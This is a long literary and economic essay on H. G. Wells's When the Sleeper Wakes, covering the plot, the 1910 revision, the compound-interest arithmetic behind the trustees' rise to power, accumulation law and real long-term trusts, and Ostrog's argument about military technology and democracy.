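# H. G. Wells's When the Sleeper Wakes and the concentration of power through technology

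## The story and its two versions

*When the Sleeper Wakes* is an 1899 English novel by H. G. Wells about a man who sleeps for 203 years and wakes as the legal owner of more than half the world. Wells revised it in 1910 as *The Sleeper Awakes*. The sleeper, a Victorian radical called Graham, has done nothing to earn his position and at first does not know he holds it. A board of twelve trustees has managed his money during the trance, and by the time he wakes they rule most of the earth in his name. The book is an early fictional study of the concentration of power, meaning the gathering of control over wealth, force and information in so few hands that others can no longer check it. It is also a hurried adventure story with flying machines, and Wells came to think poorly of it. Both versions are still in circulation, and they differ on whether the people win.

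### The plot

In 1897 an artist, Isbister, meets Graham on the cliffs near Boscastle in Cornwall. Graham has not slept for six nights, after using drugs to push himself to finish a political pamphlet. He falls into a trance in Isbister's lodgings, and no doctor can rouse him. He wakes in a glass case in a roofed-over London of thirty-three million people, with crowds outside shouting for "the Sleeper". The trustees, who call themselves the Council, lock him in two soundproof rooms for three days and tell him almost nothing.

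Men sent by Ostrog, a political boss who runs the city's wind-power works, break in through a ventilator and tell Graham that the Council means to drug or kill him. The workers revolt in Graham's name, and within a night and a day Ostrog has overthrown the Council. He shows Graham to the crowds as their Master and gives him a one-sentence speech to recite. He then runs the government himself while Graham spends the next three days learning to fly.

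Ostrog's niece, Helen Wotton, tells Graham that the workers have gained nothing. More than a third of the people still wear the blue canvas of the Labour Company, the Council's business that feeds and shelters the destitute in return for work. Graham questions Ostrog, who replies that the day of democracy is over. Graham then tours the factories in disguise. On his way back he hears that Ostrog has sent for the "Black Police", African troops already fighting the rebels in Paris. He goes to forbid it, and Ostrog seizes him, but a crowd breaks in and frees him. A second rising begins, this time against Ostrog, who escapes by air.

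At the end, the rebels race to set up anti-aircraft guns before the troops land. The large aeroplanes carrying the troops can land only on London's flying stages, some of which Ostrog's men still hold. Graham gives his property to the people, takes up the rebels' only aircraft and brings down several of the aeroplanes, while the guns begin to hit others. He attacks Ostrog's own machine, fails to bring it down, and crashes.

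Graham champions liberty, but he tells Ostrog to keep the African troops out of London partly because "White men must be mastered by white men". He has conceded earlier that this may be "an archaic prejudice", but he still acts on it. Wells describes the troops throughout in the racist language of his day.

### Who tells Graham the history

Graham has slept through everything that needs explaining, so other people must explain it to him, and their reliability varies a good deal.

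The first is an old man Graham meets on a public seat during the night of the revolt, after the Council has darkened the city by cutting off the electricity. The old man tells him how two bequests and some clever trustees produced the Sleeper's fortune. He also says that the real Sleeper died years ago and that the creature now awake is a substitute. Graham loses patience and says that he is the Sleeper, but the old man takes this for a silly joke.

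He therefore seems unreliable as a witness, and so do his dates. He places an old rising of "the Paris people" three gross of years back. Londoners of 2100 count in dozens, and a gross is 144, so that is 432 years ago, or about 1668, well over a century before the French Revolution. Yet much of what he says holds up. The two benefactors in his account are Isbister and Graham's cousin Warming, a London solicitor, and both men appear in the second chapter, talking beside Graham's body. The old man has a vague idea that Isbister grew rich from "pictures by machinery", which fits the poster business Isbister describes there. He is also well placed to hear gossip about Ostrog, because his three sons work under the wind-vanes and one of his daughters-in-law was once Ostrog's mistress.

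The old man's most important piece of gossip is that Ostrog had the Sleeper woken. He says he knows the man who injected the stimulants, at a heavy risk of killing the patient, and that Ostrog did it because the Council had twice refused him a seat. Wells provides a fair amount of support for this. As Graham wakes, he senses footsteps hurrying away. A black robe lies ready beside the glass case, and Howard, the guardian the Council has set over him, cannot understand how it got there. Black is later revealed as the colour of the revolt. Ostrog remarks, smiling, that the waking could not have come at a better moment if someone had contrived it, and later mentions a secret society that his party organised beforehand. Graham also remembers something that might have been the effect of a drug. None of this amounts to a confession, but the old man is probably right, and if he is, the popular revolution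 was a coup from the start.

Even his wild theory about a substitute has some basis. When Graham reaches Ostrog's headquarters, he learns that Ostrog has been preparing a double, whom he meant to hypnotise and show to the crowds. The revolt needed people to believe that the Sleeper had woken, so it could have managed for a time without Graham himself.

Asano, the Japanese officer who attends Graham after the Council's fall, is a calmer and better-educated guide. From a mast high above the roofs, he takes Graham through two centuries of political history. But he belongs to the staff that surrounds Graham in Ostrog's offices, and he is not very reliable on current events. He insists that things in Paris are "all right". When pressed, he admits that several African regiments are there, though Ostrog had spoken of one division. Asano also advises Graham to go to the Council House, where Ostrog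 takes him prisoner, and when Graham turns to get away, Asano stops him. He has less reason to mislead Graham about the past, because the Council is already beaten and his account of bought parties and a parliament without real power does not flatter anyone in power.

Helen Wotton is nearly the opposite case. Her picture of the nineteenth century comes from old books and is far too rosy. She believes that common men led lives of love and faithfulness, and Graham starts to correct her but gives up. But what he sees when he walks through the factories confirms her account of the Labour Company.

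The narrator gives the fullest history, though it is hard to see where he takes over. The long account in the fourteenth chapter opens with Asano explaining, moves on to what Graham "now knew clearly enough", and then continues as flat statement. The narrator knows more than Graham does. He mentions that the authorities have banned the song of the revolt and that Graham never found out. His version therefore deserves the most weight where the accounts conflict. He describes the first trustees as fusing into a single "council of genius", while the old man says they worked in cliques from the start. Ostrog says the Council has ruled for a century and a half, but the narrator says it came into the open within a century and a half of 1897, which leaves room for only about fifty years of open rule. Both can be true if Ostrog is counting the years when the Council ruled in disguise, but Wells was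 writing fast and the difference may equally be a slip.

### Haste, and the revision of 1910

The novel ran as a serial from January to May 1899 in *The Graphic* in London and *Harper's Weekly* in New York, with pictures by the French illustrator Henri Lanos. Harper & Brothers published it as a book that year. Wells used most of a preface he added in 1910 to explain why he thought he had written it so badly. He had been thirty-one, overworked and in need of a holiday. He was also working as a journalist and writing another novel, *Love and Mr. Lewisham*, which he liked much better, and he could not afford to rest until he had finished one of the two. He therefore finished the Sleeper's story well enough to sell it, intending to revise it before the book was printed. Then, soon after returning from Italy, he fell dangerously ill. He spent what strength he had on *Lewisham*, at one point with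 a temperature of 102°F, and the Sleeper's story was published as a book without the revisions he had planned.

Eleven years later Wells called the novel "one of the most ambitious and least satisfactory of my books". He explained that he had not rebuilt it because the man who wrote it had become too remote. He had acted only as "an editorial elder brother", cutting tiresome passages and mending clumsy phrases. The first chapter is consistent with this account. The scene on the cliffs is almost the same line for line in both texts, but the later version is a little drier. Wells cut a passage from the 1899 text in which Isbister wonders whether "some complex Providence" has arranged the meeting, and he removed "suddenly" from "suddenly afraid". He wrote a further preface in 1921.

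The love story was the fault that troubled Wells most. In the first version, Helen's appeal to Graham on behalf of the workers is partly a courtship. Listening to her, he forgets the city and the human race in "the immediate humanity of her beauty", and when he promises to rule he adds, after a pause, "With you." By 1910 Wells was ashamed of the romance, which he saw as the kind of thing newspaper syndicates ask for. He removed it, along with a hint that Graham might have given in to Ostrog and married Helen instead of going up to fight. The two still love each other, he wrote, but as a girl and her heroic grandfather might. The cut also changes the turning point of the book, Graham's decision to take power from Ostrog. Readers in 1899 could put that decision down partly to infatuation, but in the revision his reasons are political.

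The aircraft changed too, though Wells does not mention it in the preface. He had first imagined them before anyone had made a powered aeroplane flight. The 1899 text has two kinds. The "aeroplanes" are passenger craft with wings six hundred feet across, which are safe only in calm or moderate wind and take off from and land on specially built stages. The "aeropiles" are small, costly machines for one or two people, and Graham learns to fly one. By 1910 Louis Blériot had crossed the Channel in a monoplane, and the chapter on Graham's first flight, formerly "The Aerophile", became "The Monoplane". The new edition also has twenty-five chapters instead of twenty-four, because Graham's address to the people before the battle now has its own chapter, "Graham Speaks His Word".

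By his own account, Wells revised the ending with only "a few strokes of the pen". The first version contained suggestions that the people beat Ostrog. Wells now called these "dishonest and regrettable" and removed them, so that Graham dies "with no certainty of either victory or defeat". He thought it would still be an open question in a thousand years whether Ostrog or the people would win.

This is odd, since he also says that he had straightened out "certain indecisions at the end". He seems to mean that the old ending wavered by hinting at a victory the story had not earned, whereas the new one consistently leaves the outcome unknown. "Dishonest" is a strong word for a hopeful last chapter, but it makes sense because so much of the book shows why a crowd should lose. Ostrog argues at length that the days when the people could make revolutions are past, and a rescue in the final pages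 does not answer his argument. A reader of the 1899 text may fairly conclude that a mass rising with one aeroplane and some guns can bring down a world tyranny. The 1910 text supports neither that conclusion nor its opposite, because Ostrog is still in the air and the guns are still firing when Graham falls.

### The tales it answers

Stories about sleepers who wake in the future were familiar by 1899, and Wells's characters mention two of them. Isbister, standing over the sleeping Graham, calls the case Rip Van Winkle come true, and Warming corrects him, "It's Bellamy." He is referring to *Looking Backward* (1888), by the American journalist Edward Bellamy, in which a rich Bostonian falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000 to find that poverty has been abolished and every citizen draws an equal income. Graham remembers the book in his locked rooms, after he has seen enough of London to conclude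 that he has not woken in such a society.

Later, looking down on the city from the mast, he thinks of two gentler utopias "in an atmosphere of infinite loss". One is *News from Nowhere* (1890), in which the designer and socialist William Morris imagined a future England without money or great cities, its people scattered among gardens and workshops. The other is *A Crystal Age* (1887), by the naturalist W. H. Hudson. Wells reverses Morris's geography, with an empty countryside, ruined villages and only four cities left in Britain besides London. Wells dropped the names of Morris and Hudson from the revised edition but kept Bellamy's.

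Wells also used the same London in "A Story of the Days to Come", a shorter tale of the late 1890s about a young couple who run out of money and gradually end up working for the Labour Company, in its blue canvas uniform. The story shows what it is like to live as one of the workers, which the novel mostly does not, because Graham sees them as their owner, on a guided tour one night.

Wells borrowed more from Bellamy than the long sleep. In *Looking Backward*, the sleeper's host explains that nineteenth-century companies kept merging until the whole economy was ready to become a single business, which the nation then took over peacefully and ran for everyone's benefit. Wells keeps the mergers, but in his version a private trust absorbs the other companies, and no nation is left strong enough to take it over.

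## How a trust fund came to own the world

The trust that takes over the other companies in Wells's novel begins as the savings of one unconscious man, Graham. Summaries of the novel usually attribute its growth to compound interest, and the second chapter suggests the same. In Project Gutenberg's copy of the 1899 text, Isbister and Warming stand over Graham's body about twenty years into his trance and discuss his money. Graham had a "moderate property", which Warming now manages. It has grown because a man in a trance costs little to keep, and Isbister remarks that compound interest "has a way of mounting up". Gold is also running short, so money is gaining value.

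Warming worries more about who will look after the money after he dies. He and Graham have no relatives he trusts. He thinks Graham needs "some practically undying guardian" and has approached one or two public men without result. Isbister suggests the trustees of the British Museum, and Warming later sets up a similar board of his own. A board can replace its members as they die, so it can manage a fortune for as long as the owner sleeps.

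### The bequests and the board

The old man on the public seat tells Graham where most of the trust's original money came from. Warming bought the patent rights to Eadhamite, a road surface like toughened glass, and founded a large company. His roads put the railways out of business in two dozen years, and he bought up the old tracks and resurfaced them. The dates are tight, since Warming is already sixty-three when he talks to Isbister over the sleeping Graham. He had no children, and he left everything to Graham under trustees he had "picked and trained". Isbister, who lost two sons in a boating accident, left Graham even more. The Council therefore started with two industrial fortunes, and Graham's own savings hardly mattered.

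Both the old man and the narrator call these bequests whims, but Warming had a reason. He did not want to break up his business or let in shareholders, and a sleeping heir will never sell it, spend it or divide it among his children. The narrator treats this as the Council's great advantage over other fortunes. Its last rivals are "the great Jewish families", whom he describes as a "tacit alliance" that inheritance could weaken at any time by passing a large part of their wealth to "a minor, a woman or a fool". The idea that Jewish financiers acted together to control nations was a common antisemitic claim in the 1890s, and Wells repeats it as history. His point about inheritance holds without it, because any family fortune tends to divide as the family grows.

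The twelve trustees were able men, and they paid whatever it took to hire others. They bought land, mortgages and shares under hundreds of company names, so for years nobody could see how much belonged to one estate. They also bought newspapers and political parties. According to the old man, they "worked politics with money", then made more money by "working currency and tariffs". They used patent law to obstruct inventors who would not work with them, bought or betrayed the trade unions, held back the flying machine until it suited them, and built private police forces. In a hundred years, the narrator says, Graham had become almost the sole owner of Africa, South America, France and England.

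### The seed and the grub

Asano compares earlier changes of power in England to insects feeding inside a seed. An insect lays an egg under the seed's skin, and the grub eats out the inside. Then an ichneumon fly lays an egg in the grub, and its young hollow out the grub in turn, while the seed looks the same from outside.

In Asano's account, the landowners took power from the monarchy and ruled through Parliament. When the vote spread to millions, power passed to the party organisations that could mobilise them, and then to the businessmen who paid for the parties. The old institutions survived each change. The England of 2100 still has a legitimate king, a drunkard who performs in a second-rate music-hall, and it still holds elections every seven years. The trustees could leave all this in place because they only had to infiltrate the party organisations, which already held the power.

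The image also fits the estate, though Asano does not apply it there. Graham is the seed coat, the owner in whose name everybody acts. The trustees have taken the power that came with his ownership, and Ostrog, who would rather rule through Graham than replace him, takes over the system they built.

Asano also explains why nobody reversed the process. Many writers of the early twentieth century wanted to capture the party organisations or strip them of power. But any movement large enough to influence an election, he says, was also complex enough for rich men to undermine, split or buy. This is probably the most persuasive step in the history. It doesn't depend on compound interest, though it assumes that the rich can agree on what they are buying. Wells partly admits this difficulty, since the two groups who financed the parties began as opponents and only later worked together.

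### What compound interest can do

In an accumulating trust, the trustees add the income to the capital instead of paying it out. Wells never says how much Graham had in 1897, but £10,000 would grow over 203 years to about £4 million at 3% a year, £200 million at 5% and £9.2 billion at 7%.

These sums have to be compared with the world's total wealth, which also grows over two centuries. If that wealth starts at an illustrative £100 billion and grows at 2% a year, it reaches about £5,600 billion. Even with a 7% annual return on his fortune, Graham would then own about a six-hundredth of it.

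His power therefore depends on his share, and the share depends on the excess return, which is the amount by which the fortune's yearly growth exceeds the growth of all wealth. At the start, £10,000 is one ten-millionth of £100 billion. To own half of everything, Graham has to multiply his share five million times. If the share grows continuously at a rate *x* for 203 years, then

*e*^(203*x*) = 5,000,000

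*x* = ln(5,000,000) / 203 ≈ 15.4 / 203 ≈ 7.6% a year.

(Compounding once a year instead of continuously gives 7.9%.) If the world's wealth grows at 2% a year, the fund has to earn about 10% every year for two centuries and pay nothing out. Half is also a modest target, since Graham, repeating the old man's story back to him, says the estate swallowed "nearly all the great ownership of the world".

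Saving alone would increase Graham's share of the world's wealth, but not enough for him to own the world. Owners as a group spend some of what their property earns, so total wealth can grow more slowly than the return on investments. When it does, a fund that spends nothing increases its share. With a 5% return and 2% growth, Graham's share would multiply about 360 times over the trance, but he would still own less than 1/25,000 of the world.

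*The magic of compound interest?* (2011), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution about a gift locked up until 2936, notes that returns may or may not exceed economic growth in the long run. A fund could therefore become gigantic and still be small relative to the economy. The post makes an exception for cases where a catastrophe is likely. Long-term savers then earn more for bearing the risk, and if the catastrophe never comes, they may end up with a very large share of the economy.

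A high excess return also gets harder to sustain as the fund grows. Say the fund holds a share *s* of all wealth and grows at a rate *f*, while everyone else's wealth grows at a rate *o*. The growth of all wealth, *g*, is the weighted average of the two:

*g* = *sf* + (1 − *s*)*o*

The excess return, *f* − *g*, therefore equals (1 − *s*)(*f* − *o*). While the fund is tiny, this is essentially the gap between its growth and everyone else's, but once the fund owns half the world, the excess return is only half that gap. For the fund to keep growing 7.6 percentage points a year faster than total wealth, with total wealth still growing at 2%, everyone else's wealth must then shrink by 5.6% a year. The shrinking begins when the fund's share passes about a fifth. A fund of that size also runs out of unusually profitable things to buy, and its own purchases push up the price of whatever is left.

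Wells's timetable rules out steady compounding in any case. At a constant 7.6%, Graham would own about 0.02% of the world after a century and just under 1% after 150 years, with almost all of his gains coming in the last fifty years of his sleep. In the novel, however, the Council holds Africa and South America within a hundred years and rules openly within 150.

The bequests remove much of this difficulty. Suppose they lifted the estate's share to one five-thousandth, the equivalent of £20 million out of £100 billion. Graham's £10,000 would have needed a century at 7.6% to grow that much. The trustees would still need an excess return of about 7.8% to reach half the world in another hundred years, and it is hard to believe they could earn that by investing well. The rest has to come from politics. Tariffs, currency manipulation and patent suits can raise the fund's growth while reducing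 everyone else's, and the excess return depends on the gap between the two. The narrator blames such methods for more misery in the twentieth century than war, pestilence and famine had caused in the worst earlier times. This roughly fits the arithmetic, because in the later stages the Council can keep up its pace only by making other people poorer.

### Whether the law would have stopped it

English politicians had worried about a fund like this a century before Wells wrote. As the Scottish Law Commission recounts in a discussion paper on long-term trusts, the merchant banker Peter Thellusson died in 1797 and left about £600,000 in trust. His trustees were to accumulate the income until the last of nine sons and grandsons had died, and nobody alive at his death could receive any of the accumulated fund. One estimate was that the fund would grow to more than £19 million if the last survivor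 lived another seventy years. The family challenged the will in court and lost. Parliament could not undo the will, but it passed the Accumulations Act 1800 to prevent more like it. The Act let a person setting up a trust order accumulation only for one of four limited periods, such as his own lifetime or the twenty-one years after his death. In the debate, Lord Hawkesbury argued that so much property in one person's hands would endanger the state.

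These limits remained in force throughout Wells's life, but they are a weaker objection to the Council than they first appear, because Graham's trance gets round a good deal of the law. If a trust accumulated income for too long, the Act gave the excess to whoever would have received it without the order to accumulate. That is presumably Graham, who cannot spend it, so it goes back to the people managing his affairs. English law also had a rule against perpetuities, which kept people from tying up property for owners in the remote future by requiring every interest in a trust to become certain within twenty-one years of the death of somebody alive when the trust began. Graham is alive when it begins and is still alive 203 years later. Nothing in these chapters suggests that Wells had worked this out, and a Victorian judge might well have found some other way to stop the trustees.

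Parliament has since removed most of the limits on accumulation. The *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* repealed the modern re-enactment of the 1800 rules from 6 April 2010. The repeal covers only new trusts, and charities are generally limited to twenty-one years of accumulation, according to the Act's official notes. Other new trusts in England and Wales can accumulate income for as long as they last, according to the *Trusts, Settlements and Estates Manual*, the internal guide of the tax authority, HMRC. Parliament set the new perpetuity period at 125 years, which would have been too short for a Council without a living Sleeper.

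The Scottish Law Commission thought the old fear of vast landed estates that carried political power "no longer appears valid". It also pointed to South Africa, which has never had either rule and does not seem to have suffered as a result.

Many American states have gone further and abolished the rule against perpetuities for trusts. Sitkoff (2005), in *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income*, counted twenty that had done so, largely to attract trust business, and estimated that about $100 billion had moved to them by 2003. Kades (2019), in *Of Piketty and Perpetuities*, put the number at more than half the states and feared that the change would create a permanent hereditary class. Kades (2022), in *A New Feudalism*, reports that estate lawyers later told him some of the very richest people were already setting up perpetual "dynasty trusts".

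These trusts must support more people as families grow. The law professor Lawrence Waggoner calculated that a typical dynasty trust might have more than 100,000 beneficiaries after 325 years, according to a review on the legal site Jotwell. *A Malthusian Analysis of the So-Called Dynasty Trust* adds that taxes and administrative costs reduce the return while the number of people expecting an income keeps rising. Graham's estate, by contrast, has one beneficiary, who needs only a glass case and liquid food while he sleeps.

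The closest real arrangement is probably the "revival trust", which Bloomberg Government's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival* describes. People who plan to have their bodies frozen set money aside in case someone can one day revive them. One lawyer requires her clients to explain what they would count as revival, since some would accept a clone or an uploaded brain. But a frozen person is legally dead, and a second Jotwell review, of work by a Professor Simmons, lists the rule against perpetuities among the obstacles to such a trust. Graham's trustees avoid that rule because the world still counts him as alive, although Isbister says in the second chapter that he has no heartbeat.

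### What happened to real funds

Thellusson's trust ended in 1856, after almost sixty years. At 5% a year, its original £600,000 would have grown to more than £10 million, but by 1859 the estate was worth little more than £500,000. The Scottish Law Commission cites estimates that lawsuits over the trust produced more than 950 court orders and cost about £150,000.

Benjamin Franklin's experiment did better, but it fell short of his forecast. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money to young married tradesmen and let it accumulate for a hundred years. They were then to spend most of it on public works and let the rest accumulate for another hundred. According to *Ben Franklin Trusts* (2017), he expected each fund to reach £131,000 after the first century and £4,061,000 after the second. The first figure matches a steady return of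 5%. After two hundred years, Boston had $4.5 million and Philadelphia $2 million, according to Mental Floss' *200 year old gift from benjamin franklin to boston and philadelphia*. *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) compares the combined $6.5 million with a forecast of $36 million, and notes that the managers in both cities failed to keep the money out on loan as Franklin had asked.

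The New York lawyer Jonathan Holdeen had a plan much nearer to the Council's in scale. Roberts (1979), in *Trusts of Holdeen*, explains that Holdeen believed governments should replace taxes with the income from funds that had accumulated for long enough. In the 1940s and 1950s he put $2.8 million into trusts that were meant to grow for 500 to 1,000 years and then pay all of Pennsylvania's expenses. A 1996 newspaper report, quoted at length in Mises Wire's *The Future of Freedom Fund and the “Unimaginable Power” of the Holdeen Trusts*, describes the lawsuit that followed. The Unitarian Universalist Church, which was due a small part of the income each year, sued for all of it. It argued that the trusts would eventually absorb all the world's money and give Holdeen's descendants, who were to run them, unimaginable power. The judge agreed in 1977 that the scheme was unsound, and the Supreme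 Court of Pennsylvania (1979) treated it as undisputed that he was right to strike down the accumulations. By then the trusts had grown to more than $20 million, and the church began to receive about $1 million a year.

Sitkoff explains such failures in general by arguing that an accumulating trust can gain a disproportionate share of wealth only if its investments outperform all others, which is nearly impossible. This is a little too strong, since a trust can also gain by saving while other owners spend. But it would gain slowly, and real trusts pay fees. For a long time the law also pushed trustees towards mortgages and bonds.

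The lawsuits may matter more for judging Wells. Thellusson's family and the Unitarian church both had a claim on the money and a reason to want it immediately. Graham has no close family to sue on his behalf, and the trustees control Graham himself, the only person with a clear claim. By the time anyone else has reason to complain, the trustees have bought the politicians who might have passed another Accumulations Act.

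### Wells changes his mind

In his 1921 preface, Wells said he no longer believed any of this could happen, and he called the novel's great city "a fantastic possibility no longer possible". When he wrote the book at thirty-two, he had met few big businessmen and thought of them as wicked, able men. He now thought most of them "rather foolish plungers", more lucky and energetic than capable, and vulgar rather than wicked. Such people, he argued, could not combine to enslave the world's workers, and people with the imagination and self-control to do it would have characters "too fine and great for any such plot against humanity".

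The claim about able people is the weaker part of this. Wells gives no reason why the ability to organise the world should make a person kind, and his novel contains two counterexamples. The first Council used its "genius" for bribery, monopoly and the ruin of rival states. Ostrog is at least as capable as the trustees he overthrows, and he is no gentler.

Wells's low opinion of financiers is more plausible, but it is consistent with the novel. The narrator dismisses the Council's competitors as "the casually rich", selfish and disorganised, much as Wells described businessmen in 1921. The Council is an exception and beats them because Warming chose and trained its first members, who went on buying talent wherever they found it. A reader can therefore accept the preface and still believe in the Council, provided that such a group could appear once and hold together.

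Holding the Council together is the harder part, and on this the old man agrees with the later Wells. He is most puzzled by how as many as twelve people, with their cliques, cooperated for so long. He also says they have "slipped back". In his youth people spoke of the Council as if it were God, but he has since heard about its members' women and thinks it should have "kept to the clever ones". The estate never had to pass to a foolish heir, but trustees died, and the others could choose bad replacements. By the time the trustees declined, they owned the world, and keeping it took much less talent than acquiring it had, so they did not lose it at once. The old man dates their ruin from the two elections in which they refused Ostrog a seat.

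## How machines and organisation keep the rulers in power

The Council of 2100 is duller than the one that bought the world, but it has inherited its founders' control of the air, the police, poor relief, the news and the schools. Trustees of ordinary ability can keep these systems running, but they need staff to do it, and Ostrog overthrows the Council largely by winning its staff over.

### Aircraft and police

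The founders spent heavily on flight, then used their control of patents to withhold it until they needed it. When the Council finally shows its flying machines, nobody in London is familiar with them. Some people alive in 2100 still remember that day, so it can hardly have come before about 2010, and the Council must have suppressed flying across the world for around a century. The Wright brothers flew four years after Wells published the book, and this long suppression is one of the least believable steps in his history, since patents expire and inventors work in many countries at once.

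The Council openly breaks the law during a dispute with its workers, without bothering to bribe anyone. The old legal authorities look for a way to stop it, but they have no army or navy left, and the only ships they could turn into warships belong to the Council's Navigation Trust. The Council's companies have their own police for the railways, roads, ships and farms, and these outnumber the public forces ten to one. A minority in the House of Commons makes a last stand against the Council, and the members come out onto the terrace to find aircraft circling overhead.

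In When the Sleeper Wakes, aircraft matter to the rulers because they carry police. An aeroplane from London reaches Paris in about three-quarters of an hour and New York in two hours, so the rulers don't need a large garrison in every city. By 2100 nobody has yet fought a war with aircraft, and even in the final battle Ostrog has no bombs.

All of this depends on the aeronauts, whom Ostrog calls "the closest trades union in the world". Only sworn members may fly, and the pilot who gives Graham his first lesson is terrified of the penalties. Their secrecy keeps aircraft away from the workers, but it also makes the pilots hard for the Council to replace if they change sides.

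### The Labour Company

For people with no money, the Labour Company is the only source of help. Helen Wotton explains that it grew partly out of the Salvation Army, which the trustees bought and turned into a business, and that it has replaced the workhouses and charities. It gives food, shelter and a blue uniform to anyone who comes, at any hour. In return they work for a day, then get their own clothes back and leave with a penny or so, which they spend on a cheap dinner or a dance. The police prevent begging, so they soon return. Eventually their clothes wear out, and they must work for months to earn new ones. A mother who gives birth in the Company's care owes the Company a month's work, and the child owes it two years' service at fourteen.

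Anyone may leave at the end of the day, so Graham takes some time to see why Helen calls this arrangement slavery. The Company takes the thumbprints of people who refuse to work, so that its offices all over the world can identify these people. It can then stop their food or send them to prison. Wells described this system before Scotland Yard set up its fingerprint bureau in 1901.

Competition from other employers would make the scheme much weaker, but the Council owns most of them. The scheme's weakness is its size, because more than a third of the people now share an employer, a uniform and a grievance. Asano says the population is falling everywhere except among people under the Company, so their share should keep rising. The Company can starve one person who refuses to work, but it has no good way to respond when most of them refuse together. Stopping their food still hurts them, since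 Asano says the strikers Graham sees have either gone two days without eating or stolen their meals.

### News, schools and pleasure

The city gets its news from Babble Machines, loudspeakers that shout reports and propaganda in public halls and private rooms. In one hall Graham, the Master and nominal owner of the world, finds nearly a thousand of them, the largest fifty feet high. He is awake and listening when one announces that the Master is asleep, that he will devote his life to flying and that he has "absolute confidence in Boss Ostrog". He then learns that most comfortable apartments have a machine and asks why his doesn't. Asano supposes that Ostrog had them removed. Graham knows less about what is happening in the world than a labourer in the street does. He has spent three days among aeronauts, dancers and engineers with new gadgets, and Ostrog has told him only that there is "a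 little trouble" here and there.

The machines are less useful against the crowd. Ostrog's machine broadcasts boasts about how brutally the African police put down the rising in Paris, along with warnings not to rebel. A rival news company broadcasts the same events for excitement. Both broadcasts frighten people, but Londoners also learn from them what their rulers have done, and men in the hall begin asking whether this is the Master's doing. Later, when the Black Police set out for London, the news spreads by word of mouth.

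The schools also cannot fully control what the workers think. The Surveyor-General of the Public School Trust, who runs the elementary schools, cheerfully tells Graham that he has abolished examinations and teaches poor children little beyond obedience and industry, because learning "only leads to trouble and discontent". Yet he admits that the workers pick up socialist ideas from one another.

Hypnotists can replace years of study with a few weeks of trances, erase memories and turn young children into reliable machine-minders, but they cannot implant desires. Wells mentions this limit only in passing, though it is important to the plot because the rulers can give a worker any skill they need but cannot make him loyal.

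The Pleasure Cities remove people who might cause trouble. Ostrog describes them as places where the lazy and vicious enjoy themselves and die childless, often by paying for what the novel calls the Euthanasy. Unusually clever or good-looking workers also go there, and this is their usual way to escape the blue canvas that labourers wear. Removing these workers probably helps the regime more than stopping the lazy and vicious from breeding, as Ostrog's theory proposes, because they are among the people most likely to lead a revolt. Lincoln, Ostrog's assistant, suggests that Graham should go to one of the cities too.

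### Ostrog's argument

When Graham asks whether the world had to turn out like this, Ostrog gives him a short military history of politics. It amounts to the following argument:

Premise 1: The people whose service wins battles can demand a share of power.

Premise 2: From the archers at Crécy onwards, common men fighting in masses won battles.

Premise 3: Costly cannon, ironclad ships and strategic railways then took their place, and only the wealthy can pay for these and organise them.

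Conclusion: Common people have lost their share of power, and they will not get it back.

Ostrog's argument depends on the first premise, though he never states it. He needs a further argument to show that the change is permanent. By his own account, castles and armour created an earlier aristocracy, which the bow and the musket destroyed, so another cheap weapon might destroy the new one. He replies that the modern city is too complex for an ordinary person to understand. He adds that nature will always produce masters, ending in the "Over-man", so if the workers killed him, another master would take his place. He gives no evidence for this prophecy.

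In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage tested much of the military history. They collected figures on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and focused on 443 cases of a country at war in a given year. The average army at war grew from about 95,000 men in the seventeenth century to 480,000 in the nineteenth. Populations also grew, and the average share of people under arms stayed a little under 2%. In the twentieth century the average army reached 2.8 million and the share doubled to 3.4%.

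They then compared each country with itself before and after certain dates. They found no clear change after 1789, when the French Revolution supposedly introduced the "nation in arms". After 1859, when France first made serious military use of railways, armies at war were about two million men larger on average, and the share of the population serving was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, roughly when cruise missiles became practical, army size and the share serving both fell sharply.

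Food mostly explains the first change. Soldiers can walk to a battle, but somebody has to carry their supplies, and before railways a large army lived off the land around it. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed put. Onorato and colleagues found that each additional thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, or somewhat fewer after they allowed for population, wealth and other differences. Longer railways were also associated with universal conscription. They point to evidence that governments expecting war tended to take over railways without building more, which counts against the possibility that governments built more track because they wanted big armies. Their result for missiles is less certain, because it disappears when they leave out both world wars and because the great powers fought few wars after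 1970.

Ostrog is therefore wrong to list the railways among the machines that ended the age of the common soldier. They did more than anything else to begin its greatest period. Fifteen years after Wells published the novel, France began mobilising an army that grew to more than five million, over 15% of its people. A defender of Ostrog could answer that he was talking about control, while the study counts only soldiers. A government that runs the trains can send loyal troops to a rebellious city before the rebels can organise, much as Ostrog does with aeroplanes in Paris. That is a fair point, but it doesn't support his claim that masses of men had stopped winning wars.

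His broader principle holds up better. The study cites earlier research that links the mass wars of the twentieth century to more progressive taxes and a steep fall in the share of income going to the rich, and notes that several countries adopted universal suffrage around the First World War. Democracies put a larger share of their people under arms, though this could mean either that voters fight more willingly or that governments give the vote to people they need as soldiers. If precise long-range weapons have made mass armies unnecessary, ordinary people have lost some bargaining power, as Ostrog said they would. But Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and both still hold contested elections, so even if democracy depends on mass armies, it can outlast them by at least half a century.

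### Who deserts

The novel gives good reason to doubt Ostrog's claim that the people can no longer make revolutions, because he used them to make one only days earlier. To beat the Council, he had his party secretly manufacture a simple green carbine and hand it out in enormous numbers. Untrained workers with cheap guns are the kind of force he tells Graham is obsolete. The workers now refuse to give the guns back, and Graham sees a procession of them carrying banners against disarmament.

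The Council falls because the aeronauts, half the police and the Labour Company's workers all go over to Ostrog, who already controls the city's wind power. The aeronauts matter most, and the Council had concentrated control of the air so thoroughly that it could lose it through one man, the Master Aeronaut. At a reception after the revolution, he assures Graham of his loyalty. "As a matter of fact we bought him," Lincoln says, "Partly." The man was also afraid of Ostrog, and "everything rested with him".

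Ostrog keeps the support of the aeronauts but soon loses that of the workers. He had revived the old ideals of equality to rouse the workers against the Council, and he is surprised that they still believe in those ideals afterwards. By the time Graham questions him, there is a general strike and half the factories are empty. His authority is failing in smaller ways too. When a policeman of the Labour Company tells some men unloading barges to stop singing the song of the revolt, they sing louder and he gives up.

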